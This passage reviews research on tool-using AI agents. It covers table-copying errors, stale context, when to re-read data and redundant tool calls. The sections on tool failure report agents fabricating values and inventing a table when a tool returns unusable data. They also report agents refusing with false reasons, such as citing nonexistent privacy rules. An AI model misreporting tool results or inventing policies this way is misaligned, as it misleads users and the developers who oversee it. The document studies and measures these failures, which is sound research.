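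The share of corrupted cells is easy to misread because, according to a follow-up paper, the metric gives a table a score of zero if it has the wrong number of rows, even when every row shown is correct. If six tables out of fifty each lost one row, that would count as 12 percent corruption. A customer who looks up a single departure time is therefore probably less likely to find a wrong one than the share of corrupted cells implies. But if a missing row contains the cheapest flight, a customer looking for that flight may not find out about it.

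### Long tables

The follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), examines whether these errors grow with the length of the table or the length of the conversation. It compares two versions of the travel agent on the same stored search results. In the rewriting version, the model has the whole table in its context, and when the customer asks for "only afternoon departures", it selects the rows and writes them out. In the direct version, which the company uses, the table stays in the software. The model only turns the request into filter arguments, and a program applies the filter and sends the rows to the screen.

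In 24 scripted conversations, each run three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rewriting version got 45.7 percent of 339 turns fully correct and the direct version got 92.3 percent. To vary only the length, Hoang gave the agent the first 5 rows of a long table for each of six routes, then longer portions up to 100 rows. The rewriting version's accuracy fell from 83 percent with 5 rows to 6 percent with 100. The direct version was correct in all 93 runs.

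The position of the request in the conversation made no detectable difference. In one test, the same 16-row table appeared in 20 conversations that also contained tables of other sizes. The rewriting version handled it correctly 77.5 percent of the time, and still did so in conversations where it had failed completely on a longer table.

Stronger models handled longer tables. On portions of one 198-row table, the rewriting version's accuracy collapsed somewhere below 10 rows with GPT-4o-mini, between 10 and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 50 and 100 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors up to 25 rows and was right half the time on the full table. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and can probably handle longer tables, but the copying tests by Wen and colleagues suggest they still have a limit.

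In most of the failures, the model returned the wrong set of rows, not wrong values. Hoang examined 99 failed turns from the experiments on table size, and in 96 of them the values in the rows shown were almost all correct. In one conversation the model wrote out 55 rows of a 74-row table. The customer then asked for the afternoon flights, of which there were 11, and the model returned 45. It corrupted a flight's identifier in only 25 of 943 turns. Giving credit for each correct field raises the rewriting version's score from 45.7 to 82.7 percent.

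A program that only checks whether each value in a table appears in the tool log would pass a table with 19 missing rows. It also has to compare the number of rows and, after a filter, calculate how many rows should remain.

The comparison tests filtering as well as copying, because the rewriting version has to decide which flights leave in the afternoon, whereas the direct version leaves this to a program. A model could pick the wrong rows from a long table even if it copied perfectly. Hoang acknowledges that the two versions differ in how they store, filter and deliver the records, and that the experiment can't separate these effects. He works for the company that runs the agent. The direct version's own filter also computed the answers used to score both versions, so a bug in that filter would have counted only against the rewriting version.

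In 22 of the direct version's 26 failures, the model supplied the wrong filter arguments, so the customer saw accurate rows for a different question. With weaker models, the direct version's accuracy fell as low as 67.0 percent.

In the rewriting version, 71.9 percent of turns that followed an incorrect turn were also incorrect, compared with 31.4 percent of those that followed a correct one. Part of this difference is presumably because some conversations had long tables throughout. But when Hoang traced the values in 177 failures, up to 53 contained errors carried over from an earlier answer. The direct version can't carry errors over like this, because its program reads the stored table each time.

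Rewriting tables with more than 100 rows was also expensive, at about $2.53 per correct answer, compared with a constant $0.012 for the direct version. Only one of the rewritten answers in that group was correct, so the roughly 200-fold difference is very uncertain.

In the 1,306 turns that Hoang classified, the agent never invented a whole table when the one it needed was in its context. It invented tables only where the search had delivered nothing, and these averaged about two rows or fewer when the context held no flight data at all. The company's original prompt encouraged such inventions. In one run with that prompt, the agent made up a plausible table and then filtered it for five more turns. Correcting the prompt removed much of the problem, but the agent still invented short tables in 19 turns where it had no data.

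### When the tool returns nothing usable

Suppose get_order(4417) returns a reply marked "ok", but the total reads "[REDACTED]". The agent can tell the customer that it couldn't get the total, or it can give an answer that the reply doesn't support. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this choice.

The test set has 1,024 items from 16 fictional internal systems, such as banking, inventory and medical results. Each item asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, for example the balance of a named account. The harness forces the model to call the tool once, permits calls in the next two turns, and then forbids them. Every call for a given item returns the same unusable result, so retrying never helps. There are eight kinds of failure, with 128 items each.

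A judge model reads the question, the tool's result, the answer and a description of what the tool can do, and gives the answer one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example for order 4417 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest report | withholds the value and gives the real reason | "The order system returned an unreadable total, so I can't confirm it." |
| Unfaithful refusal | withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I'm not allowed to look up order totals." |
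| Hedged | gives a value with a warning | "The total appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted." |
| Fabrication | gives a value without a warning | "The total is 75.00", or "The total is #Zx!!" |

If N is the number of answers, and F and U are the numbers of fabrications and unfaithful refusals, then

dishonest rate = (F + U) / N.

"Dishonest" is the authors' term for an answer that misrepresents what happened. The label doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

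The main results use 688 of the 1,024 items. In the other 336, the question asks for something the tool isn't designed to provide, so an agent that declines for that reason is telling the truth. The judge sometimes labeled such answers unfaithful refusals, and a person who reviewed ten of these labels found all ten wrong.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the value returned by the tool. It gave dishonest answers to 97 of the 688 items, or 14.10 percent. Each row of the next table covers 86 items:

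| What the tool returned | Status reported by the tool | Dishonest answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The placeholder "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A record without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
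| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

When the tool reported an error, the model always relayed it honestly. All 97 dishonest answers came from the six silent failures, which were marked "ok" and had an average dishonesty rate of 18.8 percent. The overall rate of 14.10 percent therefore depends on the benchmark's mix, in which three quarters of the failures are silent. A system whose tools nearly always report an error when they fail should have a much lower rate. The benchmark's tools are simple stand-ins with scripted failures, so they can't show how often real tools fail silently.

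The rates are highest where the answer field contains something the model can repeat, and the fabrication label covers repeated placeholders as well as invented values. A grounding check could pass "The total is [REDACTED]", which is useless but matches what the tool returned, while it would fail "The total is 75.00". Repeated placeholders may well account for a good part of the 45.3 percent, and to that extent the study measures whether agents recognise unusable data, not whether they make data up.

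Removing the instruction to rely on the tool's value lowered the dishonest rate only to 10.17 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI also fabricated more often with the instruction than without it, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts that nine agent frameworks supply to developers and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. They tested three of the prompts and found dishonesty rates of 24.67 percent for CrewAI, 13.41 percent for LlamaIndex and 12.06 percent for smolagents. They suggest that CrewAI's rate is high because its prompt has the strongest instruction to give a final answer. However, the CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a simpler, single-turn procedure, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

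To check the judge's labels, one person labelled just 30 answers and agreed with the judge on 94.4 percent of those from the main set of items, which would be 17 out of 18. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also from the same family as the main model. Mistakes by the judge could shift the individual rates by several points but are unlikely to have produced the contrast between reported errors and silent failures.

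### Empty results and invented policies

In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) found fabrication in 56.6 percent of 396 runs with silent failures, four times the rate that Sethi and colleagues report. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models) answered 30 routine requests using 12 simulated business tools. Every tool reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code, or a record containing only an identifier.

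Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of fabrication. Singh's judge counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication if the agent presents it as a real result. But a working database also returns an empty list marked as successful when there are no transactions, and such an answer would pass Somerstep and colleagues' rule for absence.

The difference between Singh's labels can be very small. Singh counts it as honest when an agent tells a user it was "unable to retrieve the profile", but as fabrication when it says that no profile data is available. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when an agent reads missing data as "none", but their questions ask for an exact value, such as an account's balance, so an empty result is more clearly a failure. The two rates therefore can't be compared, and 56.6 percent shouldn't be read as the share of agents' answers that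 contain invented data.

Singh was mainly interested in agents that blame a failure on a policy that doesn't exist. With a neutral prompt, this happened in 1 of 396 runs. When Singh added instructions to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted or confidential information, it happened in 15 of 380 runs, or 3.95 percent. That rate is about 16 times higher, but the factor is imprecise because the neutral prompt produced only one case.

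Nine of the 15 cases involved a tool for medical records. In one, a user asked for a patient's allergy history, the tool returned nothing usable, and the agent refused, citing "privacy and security protocols". The prompt mentioned confidential information, so the agent had some reason to think medical records were covered. But its explanation was false, because the tool had failed. The user might then ask for permission instead of reporting a fault, and to a developer reading the conversation, the agent would appear to be following its rules.

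Sethi and colleagues also found that such refusals were rare, occurring in at most 1.74 percent of answers in the main set. Both studies suggest that when a tool fails silently, agents usually present the failure as a result and only occasionally invent a rule.

Another 84 of Singh's 480 runs produced no valid answer, and 66 of these had reached a step limit. The Llama models tended to keep retrying when the tool returned the unfamiliar error code. The 56.6 percent excludes these runs, but they may be the more expensive failure for a developer who pays for each call.

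### Requiring a status line

Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 14.10 to 0.87 percent with a short addition to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", choosing FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Of the 688 items, 92 changed from dishonest to honest and one changed from honest to dishonest, leaving six dishonest answers.

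Asking the model to verify the result worked less well. The dishonest rate was 4.51 percent when an instruction to check the tool's output replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and 6.54 percent when the check was added to the original instruction.

According to the paper, an instruction to check doesn't specify what the model should do if the check fails. The prompt still calls for an answer, so the model tends to produce one. The status line lets it write FAILED and explain instead. This fits the finding that dishonesty disappears when the tool itself reports an error, since the failure is then already labeled in the context.

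The experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation. The added text also lists what counts as a failure, including null values, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, and these match most of the silent failures in the benchmark. It makes the model give a verdict before it writes the answer, too. Either feature could explain some of the improvement. A fairer test would add the same list to the instruction to check, without the status line.

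The line helped less with the frameworks' own prompts. On the eight systems held back for the final test, the rate fell from 28.29 to 6.09 percent with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41 to 3.56 percent with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06 to 5.81 percent with smolagents'. These reductions of between a half and four fifths are useful, but smaller than the reduction of more than nine tenths with the paper's own prompt.

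A program can also read the status line. Over 99 percent of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports, while 45.8 to 49.1 percent of the answers without the line were fabrications, so a harness could withhold any answer that lacks it. A correct status line doesn't guarantee that the text below it is true, because some answers correctly stated FAILED and then gave a false reason.

Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. An agent that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, and the results don't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good record. The shop would need to test this before using the instruction, because a false FAILED on order 4417 would withhold a correct total from the customer and could lead the agent to look up the order again.

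Developers could also catch silent failures before they reach the model. If the harness checks that an order's total is a number, it can replace a reply containing "[REDACTED]" with an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues expect this to reduce dishonest answers but leave testing it to future work. The check doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but it only catches faults that a program can recognise, so it would miss a well-formed total that is out of date or belongs to the wrong order.

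## Results that have gone out of date

A claim can be grounded but out of date, as with the order that the shop cancelled after the agent looked it up. Suppose this time that get_order(4417) returns the usual record at nine o'clock, DHL collects the parcel at half past nine, and at ten the agent still tells the customer, "Your order is packed." The record was accurate when the tool returned it, unlike the outdated values in Sethi and colleagues' tests.

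Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition. Let R be a source that can change, such as the shop's database entry for order 4417, and let readⱼ(R) be what reading R at step j would return. An earlier observation oᵢ of the same source is stale at step j if

oᵢ ∈ cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R).

An observation is stale if it is still in the context but differs from what the same read would return now. The definition compares whole observations, so if only the carrier changes, the whole record is stale even though its total is still right. It doesn't cover a result that the harness has cleared to save space, although the agent may have copied the old value into a summary. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses the term differently, calling an observation stale once it is older than a set number of turns, whether or not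 it is still accurate.

### What a checker needs besides the conversation

Two runs can have identical conversations even if DHL has collected the parcel in one and not in the other. "Your order is packed" is then false in the first run and true in the second, but a checker that reads only the conversation has to give the same verdict in both. A stronger judge model wouldn't help, and neither would the full tool log, because it also contains only the tool result from nine o'clock.

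A timestamp on each result shows how old it is, and so how likely the underlying data is to have changed since. A version number that the database raises at every edit shows whether a record has changed, but checking it requires querying the database for the current number. Getting the new value requires a fresh read from the database itself rather than from a cache.

An auditor who checks the conversation a week later needs a history of the true values. *ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer business questions, generates such a history for its simulated company. When an answer is wrong, the grader looks up what was true when the agent retrieved its facts. If the answer was right then, the benchmark records a freshness error, separate from answers that were never right.

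Models don't necessarily use timestamps well. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared models' choices with people's preferences about whether an agent should call a tool or answer directly after various delays. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65 percent on the study's normalised measure of agreement. Models both skipped necessary calls and repeated unnecessary ones.

### When the newer value is already in the conversation

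A checker can catch some out-of-date claims from the conversation alone. For example, an agent might look up order 4417 twice and receive "packed" and then "shipped". A checker that accepts any matching observation will accept a claim that the order is packed, but one that uses the latest observation won't. Similarly, if a customer writes "sorry, I meant 4471", a later call with 4417 uses a number the customer has already corrected.

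Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, built OODA-Tool to prevent this kind of error. It splits each turn into four stages. The first lists the current values and where each came from, and marks values that have since been replaced. The second decides whether to call a tool, ask a question or answer. The third chooses the tools and their order, and the fourth fills in the arguments from the listed values. A program checks each stage's output before the next begins.

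In a sample of 500 turns, a model trained to write its calls directly used stale or ungrounded arguments in 7.5 percent of turns, compared with 1.5 percent for the best version of OODA-Tool. The measure doesn't separate outdated arguments from invented ones. The researchers drew the sample from "rare-error pools", so neither figure estimates how often such errors occur in ordinary use. OODA-Tool's four stages made a turn take 2.36 times as long with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

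The model didn't always use the current values, even when it had listed them correctly. Guo and colleagues also analyzed just the turns where every version they compared had reconstructed the situation correctly. In 3.9 percent of these turns, the best version's final action still contradicted its own list or decision about how to respond. The rate was 10.7 percent when one stage both chose the action and wrote it out.

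Memory systems have the same difficulty. In one case from *STALE* (2026), a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and the system had stored facts about both cities without deciding which was current. When a question still assumed Seattle, the system retrieved the old Seattle memory first and ranked the best memory about Austin tenth.

### Concord

When the newer value isn't in the conversation, other software has to supply it. Liu, Fang and Qian's system, Concord, is a layer between the harness and the sources the tools read. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records the result's position, its source, the source's version and the part the agent read. It also keeps an index from each source to the results that came from it.

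When a source changes, Concord uses the index to find the affected observations, including those in other agents' contexts. It marks an observation as out of date only if the change overlaps the part the agent read. The developer chooses whether Concord then replaces the old text, adds a warning, removes the observation from later prompts, or makes the agent read the source again.

The researchers tested a version that handles local files. It identifies each version of a file by a hash of the contents and detects changes by watching the tool that agents use to edit files. If a change is small, it patches the old text in place. A change counts as small if the text keeps its length and no more than a fifth of its tokens or two tokens, whichever is greater, change. It also counts as small if the old and new text score at least 0.78 for similarity. After a larger change, the system removes the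 text and tells the agent to read the file again. In the shop, a change from "packed" to "shipped" would probably count as small.

Patching makes later checking harder. Suppose the agent told the customer at a quarter past nine that the order was packed, and Concord then changed the record in the context to "shipped". A checker that compares the message with the patched context would flag the message, although it was accurate when sent. The tool log therefore has to keep the original result and its time. Concord also doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that the agent based on the old text, so a summary could still list the order as packed.

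The benchmark has 40 tasks that the researchers made from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several documents. For each task, they put the documents into a folder and changed a fact needed for the answer, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the altered passage, the benchmark restored the original. The agent then had the false version in its context, but the benchmark graded its answer against the true version on disk.

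Liu, Fang and Qian compared Concord with no help, with an alert that a file had changed, and with a forced diff, which blocked the answer until the agent had looked at the old and new text side by side. They also ran the tasks with files that never changed, as an upper bound.

| Help given | Claude Sonnet 5, correct of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5, tokens | GLM 5.2, correct of 40 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, correct of 40 |
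| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 589,720 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 609,750 | 23 | 31 |
| Forced diff | 36 | 1,079,420 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 502,596 | 40 | 40 |
| Files never changed | 40 | 285,417 | 40 | 40 |

For Sonnet 5, the forced diff used 1.8 times as many tokens as no help, while Concord used 15 percent fewer than no help. The saving over no help was smaller for the other two models, at 5 and 7 percent, and another set of runs might not reproduce it. Compared with the forced diff, Concord used 46 percent fewer tokens across the three models. The agent also read files less often with Concord. With GLM 5.2, for example, it read files 1.30 times per task, compared with 2.25 times under the forced diff.

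The alert worked only when the agent acted on it. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent read the file again after the alert in 18 tasks and got 17 of them right. It didn't read the file again in the other 22 tasks and got 6 right. The agent chose whether to re-read, so the two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty. But the alert doesn't contain the new value, so an agent probably can't correct the old one without reading the file again.

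The test is very artificial. In every task, a fact needed for the answer changes immediately after the agent reads it. The only source is local files, and the agent can only search, read and answer. Concord apparently detects every change, since the prototype monitors the route by which edits arrive. The perfect scores therefore show that repair works when changes are detected. In the shop, the status changes when a warehouse worker or DHL updates a database, so Concord would need a notification from that database or would have to poll it, which also takes repeated calls.

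The unaided scores don't measure how often agents rely on outdated text. HotpotQA's questions are public and come from Wikipedia, so some answers may have been in a model's training data. In 28 of GLM 5.2's 40 unaided tasks, the benchmark also held back answers that came too early. This added steps and probably explains part of the extra work compared with tasks whose files never changed.

### When a value changes on a website

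In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use a web browser. The agent sees a value on a page, the application changes it once without notice, and the agent later has to act on it. The original page stays available throughout, so the agent can always look again. The harness separately records when the application served the old value, what reached the model, when the value changed and what the agent finally submitted. A grader needs this order of events to tell an outdated value from one the agent misread.

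In one workflow, the agent booked a clinic appointment, and the clinic session moved to another location. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. It succeeded in two with a reminder to verify the location and a link to the session record, and in 15 when shown the current location. The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with the reminder, so what helped was showing it the new location. The task allowed 48 actions, and the agent also used fewer of them when shown the location.

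In the other workflow the agent approved an insurance claim according to

approved amount = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

For a claim of 900 with a deductible of 100, the right amount is 800 under a limit of 1,000, but 600 after the limit falls to 600. Without extra information, Opus 5 looked up the policy again after the change in all ten runs and got them all right. Claude Sonnet 5 looked it up again in one of ten runs, which it got right, and applied the old limit in the other nine. Showing Sonnet the current policy before it approved the claim raised its score from one to nine. That gain was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for all the tests in the paper.

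Opus 5 checked again in every insurance task but did badly in every unaided clinic task. The instructions may explain much of this difference, because the insurance task referred explicitly to the policy in force at approval and the clinic task had no such wording. If so, a shop could get some of the benefit by telling its agent to report an order's status "as of now". The workflows differ in other ways, though, and Kadu and colleagues didn't vary the wording. Each condition had only 10 or 16 tasks, each run once.

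### Outdated beliefs about the tools

An agent can also hold an outdated belief about what a tool does. In ScrambleToolBench, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as fn_x9, so the agents had to learn what each one did by trying it. Between tasks, the benchmark moved seven of the names to different tools without warning. A tool call is stale if the name it uses once ran the tool the agent wants but no longer does.

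| Model | Stale calls per task | With a persistent memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 |

Some of these calls are unavoidable, because an agent that isn't told about a change can only discover it by trying the old name. An average of 0.93 stale calls per task would fit a model that tries an old name once and then looks elsewhere, while Qwen's 3.67 suggests that it kept retrying old names. A low count can also mean that a model gave up. GPT-5.4 Mini made only 0.02 stale calls per task, but it solved no tasks. The averages seem to cover only some of the tasks, since Sonnet 5's 70 stale calls over the 100 tasks it completed would otherwise average 0.70.

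The memory, which stored what the agent had learned about each tool, roughly halved stale calls for Qwen and Gemini 3.5 Flash but slightly increased them for Sonnet 4.5, presumably because that model didn't always update its notes. Notes that were accurate when written can therefore cause wasted calls once the results they describe are out of date.

An agent can still use old information to find a tool whose name has changed. If a name now runs a different tool that the agent has already identified, the agent can try that tool's old name next, and repeat this until it finds the tool it wants. Toh and colleagues calculate that this takes an average of 4.25 extra calls per change, or 17 over the four changes in a run, for an agent that has already identified all 28 tools. None of the models used the method consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful runs took 152.4 actions with the changes and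 80.8 without them, but it had identified only about 21 of the tools before the first change, so it could not have kept the extra calls to 17.

*STT-Arena* (2026), which changes the situation mid-task, found a similar pattern. One of the main failures was that agents continued with the original plan and called the same tools with similar arguments, without first checking what had changed.

### When a fresh read pays

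Each fresh read makes an answer more current at the price of a call. Let p be the probability that the value has changed since the last read, L the loss from using the old value if it has, and C the cost of reading again, including the delay. Without another read, the expected loss is pL. With one, the agent pays C and avoids the loss, assuming that it reads the value correctly and uses it. Reading again therefore pays if

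pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

The age of the observation gives an estimate of p. If values of this kind change at a steady rate and half of them change within a time h, the probability of a change after time Δ is p = 1 − 2^(−Δ/h). Putting this into the rule gives the age at which another read starts to pay:

Δ* = h × log₂(1 / (1 − C/L)).

In an invented example, a lookup costs the shop 0.01 and half of all packed orders ship within six hours. If a wrong status costs the shop 0.50 in follow-up messages, the agent should look again once the probability p that the status has changed exceeds 2 percent, which happens after about ten minutes. If the agent is about to refund 60.00 on the assumption that the parcel hasn't left, that limit falls to about five seconds, so it should practically always look again. If the order total changes in only one order in a thousand, the expected loss from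 repeating it without a new lookup is 0.0005, which is less than the lookup would cost. Whether a repeated call is worthwhile therefore depends on which field of the record the agent needs.

Estimates of h are rough. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) fetched web pages repeatedly over a week and estimated half-lives of 22 days for pages on timeless questions, 15 hours for a middle group, and 30 seconds for real-time ones. The study counted any change to a page's main text, so the specific fact a user wanted probably changed less often. The shortest interval between fetches was about an hour, too long to measure a half-life of 30 seconds.

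The rule also assumes that the result could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that a check never lowers the expected loss of an action that the agent will take whatever the result. Some results make the action look safer and others riskier, and on average these cancel out. If the shop's agent will hand the customer to a colleague whatever the order's status, it has no reason to look up the status first. Two checks can be useful together even if neither is useful alone, for example when a refund requires both that the parcel hasn't left and that the payment has cleared.

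An agent can also decline to answer. If this costs G because the customer leaves without the information, a fresh read pays only when C is below both pL and G. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, use a related formula for facts in an agent's memory. With q as the probability that a fact is out of date, ℓ as the loss from using it wrongly and g as the gain missed by ignoring it when it is still true, a check is worth

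min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}.

This is largest when the agent is very unsure of the fact and falls to zero when the fact is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. The formula doesn't count the benefit of learning the new value, so it suits a yes-or-no check better than a lookup. For example, an order that has almost certainly shipped is still worth looking up if the customer wants to know where it is.

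Wu and colleagues tested their method in a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed. Without any checks, the agent succeeded in 85.8 percent of steps that relied on a stored fact when the fact still held, and in 6.3 percent when it had changed. Unlimited eager checking took up 70.7 percent of the agent's steps. Their method, also without a limit, stopped checking on its own at 11.0 percent. Even with a limit on its checks, it finished 4.5 percentage points ahead of unlimited eager checking.

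An unnecessary read may do harm beyond the resources it uses. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B on simulated household tasks and continued each run from the same point with and without a fresh look at the surroundings. When the model's last observation was out of date, the fresh look turned 17 of 106 runs from failure to success and 10 from success to failure. When the observation was current, the fresh look turned 2 runs from failure to success and 6 from success to failure. On these counts, even a read that used no resources would help only if 7p > 4(1 − p), where p is the probability that the last observation is out of date, so p must exceed about 36 percent.

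That threshold is very uncertain. The confidence intervals for both net effects include zero, and a second set of 100 tasks showed no net harm when the observation was current. The benefit also didn't come mainly from the new information. In a separate test, the fresh look rescued ten tasks, and eight of them also succeeded when the harness performed the look but hid the result from the model. A larger model answering a question about one order would probably be harder to disrupt.

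An agent with many values to keep current must also choose which to check first. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, add four scores for each value: its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the last check, and the model's uncertainty. Because the scores are added, an important value can still score high immediately after a check, and the agent may check it again. Multiplying the chance of a change by the loss, as in pL, avoids this.

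Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a check would improve the agent's current decision. On a benchmark where agents wait for conditions such as a package arriving, it kept at least 99.9 percent of the quality of unrestricted checking with 42 to 54 percent fewer checks. When the budget for checks was very tight, a version that also learned to save checks for later did better than fixed schedules, including one that checked less often after each unchanged result. An agent on that schedule can be slow to notice when a parcel leaves the warehouse after sitting there for days.

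## Which repeated calls are redundant, and what they cost

A call is redundant if it gives the agent no new information that the task needs. Some repeated calls are worth making because the value may have changed, so a plain count of repeats overstates the waste.

### Kinds of repeated call

Suppose the support agent has called get_order(4417) and can still see the record. If it immediately makes the same call again, the second call is an exact duplicate. If it searches the shop's help pages for DHL delivery times and then repeats the search with one extra word, the second search is a near duplicate. The agent can also waste a call without repeating one. For example, it might call get_status(4417) and get back only "packed", which the record already contains.

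Other repeats are justified. The agent may have changed the carrier and want to confirm that the change went through. The earlier call may have timed out, so there is no record to reuse. Or the agent may be polling, checking at intervals whether something has happened.

Polling is the hardest to classify because its results often look identical. If the agent checks once an hour whether the parcel has left, it may read "packed" five times in a row, but each time it learns that the parcel is still in the warehouse. If it checked every second, most of the calls would be redundant. How often it is useful to check depends on how fast the status can change, which can't be determined from the calls or their results.

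### Rules for finding redundant calls

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, a paper on training agents to make fewer calls, use a rule that a program can apply to the tool log. It measures the similarity of two texts by the words or tokens they share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of distinct tokens in the two texts. A call is a near duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, its arguments have a similarity of at least 0.8 to that call's arguments, and its result has a similarity of at least 0.9 to an earlier result.

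Adding one word to a five-word search gives a similarity of 5/6, or about 0.83, so the new search can count as a near duplicate. Replacing one of the five words gives 4/6, or about 0.67, so it can't. The condition on results protects some useful repeats. If the record for order 4417 splits into eight tokens (four field names and four values), changing "packed" to "shipped" leaves seven shared tokens out of nine, or 0.78, so the rule doesn't flag the call. But in a record with 100 distinct tokens, the same change gives 99/101, or 0.98, and the rule would flag the call even though it showed that the order had shipped.

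*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents whose customers change their minds mid-conversation. Its redundancy ratio is the share of calls that either exactly duplicate another call within three turns or exceed a limit of two calls to the same function, apparently within a single turn. If a customer asks about three orders and the agent looks them all up at once, the third lookup counts as redundant even though it fetches a different order.

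Coding agents often have good reasons to repeat a command, such as rerunning tests after editing the code. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a "Duplicate Step" as a highly similar call repeated without a substantive change of state. It exempts reruns that validate a change, commands whose output varies over time, and intended batches. For voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to flag unjustified calls. These include calls repeated with the same parameters "after a successful prior response", which excludes retries after a fault, and calls whose results an earlier response already contained.

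The next table applies these four criteria to the shop. Except in the second row, the repeat comes within three turns.

| Later call | Adds needed information | Near-duplicate rule | Redundancy ratio | Duplicate Step | Voice-agent criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| get_order(4417) again at once | no | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| get_order(4417) ten turns later, just to repeat the total | no | flags | passes | flags | flags |
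| get_status(4417), when the record already gives the status | no | passes | passes | probably passes | flags |
| get_order(4417) after changing the carrier | yes | passes | flags | passes | unclear |
| get_order(4417) after a timeout | yes | passes | flags | unclear | passes |
| get_order(4417) an hour later, with the order still packed | yes | flags | flags | passes | unclear |

Some definitions also depend on what happens later. The judge prompt in *ET-Agent* (2026) defines a call as redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused in later reasoning, or doesn't contribute to the final answer. Suppose that before offering a refund, the agent checks whether order 4417 has shipped, and the customer then decides to keep the goods. The lookup was prudent, but it would count as redundant because its result went unused. Such a definition can be used to count the calls a run could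 have done without, but it's a poor guide to whether the agent should have made them.

### How common redundant calls are

Ye and colleagues report the largest share of runs with redundant calls in these studies. They examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require long sequences of searches and other tool calls. A judge model marked calls that the agent could have deleted or merged with a neighbouring call. It marked at least one call in 183 of the 221 runs, or 82.8 percent. The rate was 85.7 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model and 80.2 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model.

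Ye and colleagues also report that 68.0 percent of all calls in the 221 runs were removable, based on the judge's labels rather than the near-duplicate rule. The 183 runs averaged 5.7 removable calls each, which makes roughly 1,040 removable calls out of about 1,530.

The judge marked near-repeats of earlier calls as removable, along with off-topic searches, extra checks of facts the agent had already established, and groups of calls that one better call could have replaced. In a separate labelling of 7,964 calls made by the 9-billion-parameter model and its trained versions, it marked 61.0 percent of the untrained model's calls as removable, or about five per question. More than half of these were probably repeats, since training the model to make fewer calls eliminated about 2.8 repeated calls per question. The near-duplicate rule flagged 1,307 of the 7,964 calls, and the judge marked 99.8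 percent of those as removable. But the untrained model alone made about 2,500 removable calls, so the rule found at most about half of them.

The judge had the reference answer for this second labelling, and knowing the answer makes many searches look pointless that weren't pointless to an agent still looking for it. But the untrained model and a version trained to make fewer calls both answered the same 37 questions correctly in every run, and the trained version used 57.5 percent fewer calls on them. So many calls were unnecessary, at least on questions the model can reliably answer.

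The 183 runs with removable calls had very different error rates depending on the pattern. A run can appear in more than one row:

| Pattern | Runs | Runs with a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls that added no relevant information | 166 | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 116 | 68.1% |
| Side searches after ignoring a useful clue | 76 | 73.7% |

Repetition may cause some of the wrong answers, but a hard question can also cause both the repetition and the wrong answer. In one run, only 5 of 20 calls advanced the task. A link to the table the model needed appeared in the search results at six steps, but the model never opened it and reached the 20-call limit without answering.

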